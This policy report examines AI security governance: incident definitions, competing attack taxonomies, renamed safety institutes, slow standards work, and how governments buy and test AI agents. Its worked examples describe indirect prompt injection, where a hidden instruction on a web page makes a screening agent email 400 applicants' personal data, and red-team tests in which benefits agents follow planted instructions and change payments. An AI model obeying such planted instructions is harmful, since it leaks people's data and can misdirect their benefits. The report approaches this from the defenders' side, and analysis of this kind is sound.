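An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

This definition fits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice better than it fits an attack on a developer. If a spy copies a company's model weights, that is one of the worst security incidents the company can have, but the loss comes from the theft and not from anything the AI system did. The theft might count as a hazard, because somebody could later use the stolen model to cause harm, but a security team would want to report it immediately as an incident, with details of how the spy got in.

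The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", to decide when reporting is compulsory. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) reproduces the Act's text on these deadlines. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, until at least December 2027.

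How an incident is classified also determines which law applies. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the European Commission's draft guidance has banks and other financial firms report major computer failures and cyber incidents under a financial-sector law. They file an additional AI Act report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan decisions or privacy violations. A bank that labels a leak only as a "cyber incident" could fail to file the AI Act report.

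No single definition of "incident" will suit every reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews the literature and nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, and treats a system's policy goal and the types of incident it covers as design choices. Another choice is whether an incident must have already caused harm. A regulator looking for lawbreakers might want reports only of harm that has happened, while engineers trying to prevent the next accident would also want reports of near misses.

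### Why attacks need different information

Seven of the 29 fields in the OECD's reporting framework are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the name of the AI system, and the name of its developer are optional.

Perset and colleagues chose the fields from 88 candidates in four existing sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's own monitor of incidents in the news. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. None of the four sources was built for security teams, which helps explain what is missing from the fields.

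*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, argues that accidents and attacks need different information. In one accident it describes, a traffic camera in Britain read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, so an unrelated person received a fine. In one of the attacks, an AI trading agent reportedly transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, after someone sent it fraudulent prompts.

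The post compares two camera failures. In the first, a facial recognition camera fails to recognise people with certain features as human, and investigators need to know whom it harms and how. In the second, burglars learn to alter their faces so that a home security camera ignores them. Investigators then also need to know how easily others could copy the trick, how many people already know it, how common the camera is and whether other products contain the same parts. The OECD framework doesn't cover these additional details.

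Those facts matter because publishing a report can help the next attacker. If attackers already know about a weakness, a public warning helps defenders more than it harms them. The post argues that the case for keeping a weakness secret until the maker can fix it is stronger when hardly anyone knows about it. The framework has an optional field for "steps to reproduce the incident", which would help engineers find the fault in a camera that misreads shirts but could give attackers instructions for repeating an unpatched prompt injection.

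The post also argues against putting security fields in every report, because requiring a detailed account of an attack from someone who is reporting discrimination would bury the important facts. It suggests either separating security incidents from other reports or adding fields that apply only to them. Either option would need a way to move a report from one route to the other, since people often don't know at first whether an accident has exposed a weakness that attackers could use.

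ETSI found the same split while drafting its specification, and noted that the different needs of "AI safety" and "AI security" divide reporters into separate groups. In March 2026 it turned the OECD fields into a format that software can use to exchange data. The format has a field for wrongful or unintended use, but none for a vulnerability or an attack technique. ETSI also changed the OECD's severity scale, perhaps by accident, by listing "incident" twice and leaving out "disaster". It has named a third part of the specification, a "security container", where fields for vulnerabilities and attack techniques would naturally belong.

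### One leak in five vocabularies

Suppose an agency in the EU gives its screening agent a web browser to view applicants' portfolios. An attacker applies for a job and links to a page with an instruction hidden in the text. The agent opens the page, follows the instruction and emails a file with the names, addresses and health details of 400 applicants to an outside address. The agent had permission to email anyone, although its job only required it to email colleagues.

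If staff say that a "poisoned" web page caused the leak, investigators might look for data poisoning, even though nobody touched the training data. NIST classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction comes from material the model reads rather than from its user.

| Vocabulary | How it would describe the leak | Facts with no set place |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then removal of data through the agent's email tool | Number of applicants, harm to them |
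| OWASP's LLM list | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency | Order of events, attacker, number of applicants |
| NIST's taxonomy | An attack on a deployed system, aimed at private data, by someone who controls a page it reads | The agency's choice of permissions, number of applicants |
| OECD framework | An incident that harms fundamental rights, with the AI system as a direct cause or contributing factor | Attack technique, permissions, whether other users are exposed |
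| Data protection law | A personal data breach | Model, hidden instruction, attack technique |

ATLAS would be the most useful to an analyst searching the logs. OWASP's "excessive agency" entry best identifies the agency's own mistake. NIST's taxonomy would show that the attacker needed one web page and no access to the model, so many people could attempt the same attack. None of the three is an incident reporting form, so an analyst would have to record the number of victims somewhere else.

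The OECD form does have a field for harm, but privacy is not one of the harm types. The closest option is "human or fundamental rights", while privacy appears in an optional list of principles. The agency and the developer might also choose different causes. The agency might tick "intentional misuse" because of the attacker, and the developer might tick "human error" because of the email permission. The number of incidents recorded under each cause would then depend on who filed the reports.

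The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires different information. The agency must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice must cover the kinds of data, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and what the agency is doing about them. Because health details are involved, the agency would probably have to tell the applicants too. The agency could honestly describe the event as an email containing 400 applicants' details that went to the wrong address. The authority could act on that to protect the applicants, but the notice wouldn't warn other users of the same agent.

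A language model could later extract the missing facts from a free-text box, but only if the reporter thought to write them there. The agency's data protection officer may never have heard of indirect prompt injection, and the engineer who understands the attack may not know how many applicants were in the file. The five descriptions also lack a shared reference number that would let somebody combine them afterwards.

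### The renamed institutes

Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This focus largely matches the second of the two senses that Gekker and colleagues separate, with crime added.

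It is less clear how much the work changed. In a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle said the team had "always focused on" these priorities, and Computer Weekly quoted him saying its work "won't change". But the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would no longer focus on bias or free speech. Kyle's assurance is consistent with both changes if bias had been a small part of the work. Even so, an employer that wants government help to test a hiring model for discrimination has less reason to approach the institute. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the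 risks posed by advanced AI", which fits both its old name and its new one.

The United States removed "safety" from its AI institute's name but did not replace it with "security". In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would remain part of NIST and would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. The British and American bodies therefore cover much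 of the same subject matter under quite different names.

A year later, in May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations, the NIST AI Consortium. NIST announced new aims for the consortium, including AI adoption and the promotion of American technology, and said it would continue "some" of its earlier work. Two months later, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that "much" of the earlier work would continue, and listed security among the areas of emphasis.

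The consortium's aims have changed, but less than its name alone suggests. Its six task groups show considerable continuity. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, run with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack, and still has "bias effects" in its name.

### Disagreements that definitions can't settle

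Observers disagree about what the American renaming meant. Carvao (2025) reads it as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The two focus on different things, since the testing of models for dangerous abilities continued while the government's stated reasons for it changed. Lutnick complained, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. Someone who agrees with him and someone who wants public bodies to test AI for discrimination could define every term the same way and still want different institutes.

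Gekker and colleagues favour a shared terminology but accept that clearer definitions can't resolve every disagreement. They recommend separating out the disagreements that come from different assumptions or goals, and documenting them instead of trying to remove them. They also warn that standardising too early could suppress useful differences in a field that is still changing quickly.

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to replace the disputed word with a full description of what each side wants. If an agency and its supplier disagree about "red-teaming", they can list the tests, the systems in scope and the attackers to imitate. This should clear up the misunderstanding, though they may still argue about the price. Describing "safety" in full helps less when a developer thinks its duty ends once a model does what the customer asked, while the agency expects the developer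 to prevent harm to applicants as well. That dispute is about responsibility, and either the parties would have to settle it in the contract or a legislature would have to.

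## Why has no common practice formed?

Organisations secure AI in different ways partly because they use different vocabularies, but also for reasons to do with time, secrecy, law and money.

In 2020, organisations had little AI security practice to share. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to whoever was responsible for securing the infrastructure. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular programming libraries such as TensorFlow already withstood such attacks. One organisation that rented its AI expected the provider to handle security.

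The survey's best-known figure, that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, comes from its introduction. The results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. A later post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, repeated the introduction's figure and called all 28 organisations "businesses", although four were government bodies. The sample included no startups, and most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields in the United States or Europe.

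In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations surveyed had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. About 40% repeated the review periodically, while 24% reviewed tools only once. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

In February 2026, ISACA, an association for auditors and security professionals, asked 681 people in Europe which AI governance framework their organisations used. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 45% used the EU AI Act, 26% used NIST, and 26% followed no framework. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system after a security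 incident. Some of them may have had jobs that gave them no reason to know, and ISACA sells AI training and credentials. Most organisations now check their AI tools in some way, but these surveys give no evidence that they check the same things.

### Standards take years to write

A standard often takes 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The EU's planned cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems fits that range. Work began in November 2024, according to DIN (2026), Germany's standards body. The draft, *prEN 18282* from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, was due to go to national standards bodies for comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the final version in January 2027.

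Slow institutions, as well as fast-changing models, have delayed a common practice. Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay in the EU's AI standards to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in a very large committee. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a shared format for disclosing AI risks, argues that procurement cycles and formal ratification set the pace, however fast models develop. For example, the EU's data protection law took six years to go from proposal to enforcement, and ISO 27001, a general standard for information security, took about a decade to spread widely among companies. Slow adoption predates modern AI, but a three-year delay does more damage when the technology changes every few months.

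Standards writers can respond to changing techniques by revising the text often or by keeping it vague. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that a standard asking only for "best practices" gives little guidance to users or auditors. The European draft takes a middle course. It names types of attack and measures against them, but if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This keeps the standard usable as techniques change, but two suppliers could comply with quite different protections, and a government buyer would have to judge both justifications.

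Speeding up the standards work also has drawbacks. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an "exceptional and temporary" measure under which a draft that national bodies approve at the comment stage skips the formal vote, and their comments go into the next version. They also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI standard setters’ pause of consensus process has international fallout* that ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, then declined to develop two of the AI Act standards in parallel with the Europeans. Europe may therefore get its standards sooner but share fewer of them with the rest of the world.

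### Secrecy on both sides

Good security guidance depends on knowing which attacks happen and which defences work. Gekker and colleagues argue that a small number of companies hold much of the most important knowledge about securing advanced AI, with few norms or channels for sharing it. If one company discovers an attack, others often don't hear of it until it happens to them. The information also goes out of date quickly, since a vulnerability may stop mattering within months as models change. Analysing it can require expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity, which few people have.

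Governments classify much of what they know about state attackers to protect their sources, so a company whose staff lack security clearances has to plan its defences from public reports. Gekker and colleagues believe that these reports cover only a fraction of the attacks on the most valuable targets. Policymakers, in turn, have limited information about how developers test and monitor their systems and how well the protections work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

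Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet about security flaws. Suppose the maker of a CV-screening agent finds that hidden text can make the agent email files to strangers. If the company warns its competitors in writing, a customer who later suffers a leak could cite the warning as evidence that the company knew about the flaw. A full technical account might also reveal trade secrets about how the agent filters its inputs. If the competitors then agree to delay a risky feature, they may have to convince an antitrust authority that they were protecting customers and not limiting competition.

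Gekker and colleagues list antitrust, liability and contracts among the barriers to sharing information, and recommend research into legal protections and a dedicated information-sharing body. They don't count how often companies have withheld warnings for legal reasons. Companies' legal fears are plausible, but nobody has shown how much information they would share without them.

### Who pays for protection

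A company that spends more on security than its competitors may have to charge more or release its models later. Defending against ordinary threats can still be worth the money, because a break-in is expensive. Protection against a foreign intelligence service is harder to justify commercially. Gekker and colleagues explain that each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. If a hostile state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the developer bears only part of the loss.

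Customers do pay for some kinds of security, such as confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that even the cloud host's administrators can't read. Customers can also verify cryptographically that the right software is running there. Gekker and colleagues report that organisations in regulated industries increasingly want this assurance, and that offering it is becoming a competitive advantage. But while a recruitment agency has good reason to pay to keep applicants' data private, it has much less reason to pay extra to stop a foreign state from copying the supplier's model.

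### Incentives to write another framework

New frameworks often begin with a list of what the old ones lack. *STRIDE-AI* (May 2026) proposes a new framework after arguing that MITRE's ATLAS has no workflow for assessments, that OWASP's LLM list has no method covering a system's whole life, and that Google's guidelines depend on Google's own infrastructure. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (October 2026) proposes another on the grounds that existing guidance doesn't turn evidence into reproducible results. Chang and colleagues at Cisco justified their framework partly by pointing out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't prescribe controls.

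Many of these gaps are real, but someone who wants an assessment workflow for ATLAS could also write one and offer it to MITRE. Academics can publish a new framework as a paper, and may get less credit for improving someone else's. A security company can design a scheme that suits its products, and a standards body can sell the documents it publishes, as happens with the European draft. This doesn't prove that money or credit was the main motive in any particular case. Some organisations do give up control, as Google did when it gave CoSAI the data behind its risk map.

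"When our students ask which AI security framework to follow, they get different answers," said Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in the institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). SANS, OWASP, NIST and others formed the MOSAIC group in April 2026 to coordinate their guidance instead of writing another framework.

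### Voluntary and binding rules

Governments also disagree about what to make compulsory. The EU, South Korea and California have passed AI laws with binding duties, while China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer that sells in all these places has to follow the laws but can choose which of the voluntary documents to follow.

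When developers write their own rules, similar labels lead to different actions. In the versions the report examined of developers' published policies for their most capable models, a "high" rating at OpenAI meant the company had to apply security controls and safeguards. At Microsoft it meant further review and mitigation, and at Meta it meant the company should not release the model. Nvidia used a score from 1 to 5 instead. An official who knows only that a developer rated a model "high" can't tell whether the developer still plans to release it.

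### What experts think is missing

*AI Security Priorities*, the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, is useful evidence of what specialists would fix first. The researchers invited 30 experts to an initial interview, and five accepted: two government officials, one person from industry and two from non-profits. The interviews helped produce a list of 60 possible projects.

Seven experts from industry, four from government and three from civil society then attended a workshop. They suggested more projects, which brought the total to 68 after the researchers removed duplicates. Each participant rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for similar work already under way.

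To set the top projects apart, the researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They averaged the converted ratings and calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula divides the credit equally among existing efforts and the new one. For example, a project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 3 would score 10 if nobody else was working on it, but 2 if four other groups were.

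| Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score | Published rank |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Government intelligence sharing with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | Part of information sharing |
| An organisation for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 0.08 | Part of information sharing |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 | Part of information sharing |
| Incident response playbooks | 11.50 | 1.00 | 3rd for cost-effectiveness |
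| Security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | 7th for cost-effectiveness |
| Standard taxonomy | 15.20 | 0.51 | 9th for cost-effectiveness |

The researchers merged the first three projects into one priority, which ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies ranked first for importance, and a public hub for security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Security audits of AI companies had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the published cost-effectiveness list omits them because they already appear on the importance list. Including them would move playbooks, information sharing, standards and the taxonomy down one place each.

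The scores suggest that the experts saw a shared taxonomy as worthwhile but less important than getting information to the people who need it. The cost-effectiveness formula divides a project's importance by a figure that combines effort with existing work. The figure implied by the scores is 11.5 for playbooks, about 30 for a taxonomy, about 60 for standards and more than 400 for a sharing organisation. The sharing organisation therefore scores poorly on cost-effectiveness because it would be hard to set up, many people are already trying, or both.

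The exact ranks mean little because small changes in scoring could alter them. A 5 counts for 100 and a 4 for only 10, so a single participant who raised the taxonomy from 4 to 5 could have moved it from ninth place to fifth. The deterrence strategy beat intelligence sharing by just 0.14 points. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited partly through professional networks, and that they could have missed private work. This last limitation would matter most for projects such as playbooks, which companies may write but never publish.

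Some authors could also profit from the recommendations. Gekker, Lahav and Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the study. Another author, Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. According to the paper's disclosure statement, the recommendations could expand the market for both companies. Specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and a risk framework for agents ranked fourth.

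The workshop participants and the seven assessors gave the scores, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the authors' interests had influenced the recommendations. These safeguards are reasonable, although seven of the 14 participants came from industry and might share some of the same interests. The paper's explanations of why companies don't share information or invest enough are informed opinion, not workshop findings, because individual authors wrote them from their own knowledge and research.

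### The case for several frameworks

Having several frameworks may be reasonable. A programmer may want ten common mistakes on one page, while an auditor needs a long list of controls with evidence for each. One document for both would probably serve neither well. *Position* argues that full global consensus isn't necessary, and that buyers and auditors need only a small common format for exchanging information about risks.

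Standardising early can also entrench the wrong practice. The European draft largely follows the list of attacks in the AI Act, which became law in 2024. It has separate clauses on prevention, detection and response for each of data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. It covers threats related to generative AI, including large language models, in a single clause about a page long. Some of the earlier clauses may also apply to prompt injection. Still, the structure suits a classifier better than an agent that reads strangers' web pages and sends email, and changing it would require another round of drafting.

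Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have had a similar argument about their methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) considers the objections that the field is too young for standards and that its techniques will soon be replaced. It answers that researchers can start with open discussion and drafts they keep revising, because the field will be hard to organise once it has grown too large and varied.

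Waiting can also entrench bad practice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if formal standards take too long, large companies' schemes will become the standard by default. It takes as its model the early internet, where the TCP/IP protocols developed through fast, open revision and overtook OSI, a rival set of standards developed more slowly and rigidly.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different parts of AI security. Researchers are still learning how to stop prompt injection, so a technique made mandatory now could soon be obsolete. There is less reason to wait to agree on whom to call after an attack or how to number incident reports, because a mediocre choice would still be useful and people could change it later.

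### What agreement on terms would leave unsolved

If every developer, agency and standards body adopted the same glossary, committees would spend less time on definitions, incident reports would be easier to compare, and it would be harder for new frameworks to present old ideas under new names. Gekker and colleagues describe clear categories of security incidents as a prerequisite for nearly all other work on information sharing.

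Most of the other obstacles would remain. Intelligence agencies would still have sources to protect, and company lawyers would still worry that a written warning could be used as evidence in court. Security against foreign states would cost a developer more than it earns. The EU would have binding rules while other governments prefer voluntary ones, and European standards would need the approval of national bodies. People would still have reasons to publish new frameworks, though readers could compare them more easily.

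## What goes wrong when governments buy AI systems?

An agency that buys an AI system has to choose among the competing frameworks and definitions and write its choice into a contract. If the contract leaves something out, such as the right to repeat security tests after an update, the agency may have to pay extra for it later or do without.

A government department that pays disability benefits might want an AI agent to process claims. The agent would read application forms and doctors' letters, compare them with the rules, update case records and draft decisions. People outside the department would write most of what the agent reads, and a mistake could leave someone without income.

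In the United States, the main rules for government purchases of AI are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. It applies to contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed since then. A companion memorandum covers how agencies use AI. Both aim to speed up adoption as well as manage risk. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

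The purchasing rules exclude intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. But the rules do apply to a word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI features. An office suite with an AI assistant could therefore be covered or exempt, even if the assistant processes the same doctors' letters as the benefits agent.

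### Writing the requirements

Before asking for bids, the agency has to bring together staff with different expertise, list the likely risks and judge whether the system will be "high-impact". AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to government services. The benefits agent would probably qualify, although the agency could argue that the agent only prepares a draft and the decision is based mainly on the caseworker's judgement.

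The companion memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, stop or pause the use of non-compliant systems, and publish any waivers with reasons. These practices help a claimant who receives a wrong decision, but they don't specify which attacks the agent should withstand.

OMB encourages agencies to describe the results they want and let vendors propose how to achieve them. This works well for speed and accuracy, because the agency can count how many claims the agent handles correctly. Security is harder to specify this way because the result depends on how hard someone tries to break the system. A requirement that "the agent must resist prompt injection" doesn't specify how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets, or how often an attack may succeed. The agency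 could take a definition from NIST's taxonomy and a control from the Cloud Security Alliance, but it would have to choose the acceptable rate of successful attacks itself.

An agency also has to specify in its tender exactly which product it is buying. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial version of Claude, a language model from the developer Anthropic, and the model refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic also had a version for national security users, Claude Gov, with different safeguards. The commercial version can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. These details come from a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic worked with its partners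 and the government to resolve the CDC's problem, which wasn't an attack. But a security test of one version would be weak evidence about the other, and an agency that specified only "Claude" in its tender could receive either.

One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, recommends in a comment to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), that the federal government require one for every AI purchase. The list would include the sources of the data, the earlier models the system builds on, and the other companies that supplied parts.

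For an agent, the list should also include add-ons. FDD cites a security firm's analysis of ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent "skills", which found 824 harmful skills among about 10,700. A list would let the agency check quickly whether its benefits agent used a newly discovered malicious skill, though it wouldn't show that a component is safe. For such checks to work across government, vendors would have to name and number components the same way.

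### Comparing bids

OMB requires agencies to test the systems vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable". It also wants vendors to demonstrate their products in conditions close to real use, and suggests that agencies consider building a test environment on their own networks. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it must use data it has defined itself, and the vendor should have no access to that data, so that it can't tune its product to the test.

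The tests may still miss security problems. If the benefits agency runs 1,000 old claims through each agent, it will learn how often each one makes a mistake with honest paperwork, but nothing about prompt injection unless somebody adds hidden instructions to some of the letters, which OMB doesn't require. Most organisations in the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey said they assess AI tools' security before deployment, but an organisation could say this after running either kind of test, or after only reading a vendor's marketing material.

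Suppose two vendors, Alder and Birch, bid for the benefits contract. Alder is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, which means an auditor has confirmed that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects failings. Birch has no certificate but submits a red-team report. Testers hid instructions in 200 documents, and Birch's agent followed the instructions in three of them (1.5%).

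| The agency's question | Alder's certificate | Birch's red-team report |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent follow hidden instructions? | Doesn't cover this | 3 times in 200 attempts |
| Could an attack change a payment? | Doesn't cover this | Unknown, because the testers had switched off the payment tool |
| Does the evidence apply to the version on offer? | It applies to the company's processes | No, the testers used an earlier model |
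| Will the company keep assessing risks? | Yes, for activities within the certificate's scope | Doesn't cover this |
| Who did the checking? | An outside auditor that Alder paid | An outside team that Birch paid |

Both documents may be accurate, but they cover different things, so the agency can't score Alder on resisting attacks or Birch on managing risks. If it awards points for "security evidence", the result will depend on which kind of document the evaluators happen to trust.

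Birch's 1.5% is also hard to interpret. With only 200 attempts, the true rate for documents like these could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.3% and 4.3%. And an attacker may be able to try more than once:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts

If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, someone who sends 100 letters has a 78% chance of getting at least one hidden instruction through. This assumes the attempts are independent and the success rate stays the same. In practice, an attacker might improve with experience, or an alert agency might notice the attack after ten letters.

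Now suppose the government has a common requirement for agents that read documents from the public. An independent team runs 1,000 attacks against the exact version being sold, with the agent's tools connected to a copy of the case system. It counts how many hidden instructions the agent follows and how many payments it changes. Alder's agent follows 40 instructions but changes no payments, because it can only prepare a change for a caseworker to approve. Birch's agent follows ten instructions but changes eight payments.

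Birch's model resists prompt injection better, but Alder's product does less damage when an attack succeeds. The agency couldn't have learned this from either vendor's original evidence. It would still need to find out how often a busy caseworker would approve a fraudulent change. It could also ask both vendors for the kind of management evidence that Alder's certificate provides.

A common test can become unreliable if vendors train their models to pass it. The government could publish the method and scoring but keep the test documents secret and replace them regularly, in line with OMB's rule on evaluation data. It would also need enough skilled testers.

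For now, agencies mainly share what they have learned. OMB told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, to publish purchasing guides and build an online repository of tools, sample contract clauses and negotiated prices. Only executive-branch agencies can use the repository, so a state benefits office can't copy a good security clause from it, and vendors can't see which clauses to prepare for.

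### Authorising the system

An agency official must sign an authorisation to operate before the agency can start using an AI system that handles its information. For cloud services, much of the evidence can come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies reuse one security assessment. In 2025 FedRAMP began introducing 20x, a faster process that relies more on automated checks.

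FedRAMP assessments draw on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue covers much of what the benefits agency needs to know about the cloud service, such as who can log in and whether the host encrypts the data. FDD argues that it has gaps for AI agents in access control, identification, audit records and the supply chain. For example, investigators need to attribute each logged action to a specific actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents. If one agent reads a letter and another changes the payment, a log that names only the second may not show where the attack began.

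NIST has been writing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI. In March 2026 FDD noted that the overlays for agents were unfinished, although federal agencies had begun using agents. FDD also found that NIST's secure development guidance for generative AI covers building the model but not deploying or operating an agent. An official who authorises the benefits agent therefore has to decide which extra controls to demand, and an official at another agency may decide differently about the same product. FDD based its comment on reading the documents and didn't count how often these gaps have led to attacks.

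FDD suggests starting from the outcomes that an agency can't accept, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory developed for protecting industrial systems. The benefits agency might decide that no agent may send money to a new bank account until a person has confirmed the account with the claimant. Engineers could then enforce this rule in the payment software, whatever the model does. The official could authorise that part of the system without knowing the exact success rate of prompt injection. This method is less useful for harms that nobody anticipated, so FDD combines it with monitoring and human oversight.

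Military purchases follow different rules. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems and to include them in its contracts. The section builds on existing cybersecurity frameworks, which should spare defence contractors some duplicate work. But a company that sells the same agent to the benefits agency and the Pentagon may still have to prepare two sets of evidence.

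### Monitoring it after purchase

An AI product can change a great deal after an agency approves it, because the vendor may replace the model, connect a new tool or rewrite the model's instructions. OMB requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every three or six months. The vendor must give the agency the access and time to do this. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, the vendor must report the results in enough detail for others to verify them where practicable.

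The rules on updates are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, and that vendors roll back any version that falls short. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features. If the benefits agency omits these terms, Birch could install a new model the day after a test, and the agency might not test it for another six months.

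FDD wants agencies to repeat security tests after every "significant" model update, but vendors and agencies may disagree about what is significant. A common definition could list the changes that trigger a new test, such as new model weights, a new tool or wider permissions. Vendors could then plan for the tests, and agencies using the same product would test it after the same changes.

Contracts also have to specify who monitors for attacks. Anthropic can't view the prompts that Pentagon users send to Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so it can't detect an attack hidden in them. With a commercial cloud service, the vendor may be able to see much more. If the benefits agency moves from a commercial cloud service to an arrangement like the Pentagon's without changing its monitoring plan, it may assume that the vendor is still checking for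 suspicious prompts.

When one agency finds a weakness, others need to hear about it. OMB says a contract may not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests its system or the results, but doesn't explain whether "internally" includes other federal agencies. A cautious lawyer could decide that it doesn't, and the next agency would have to pay for the same test.

### Replacing the system

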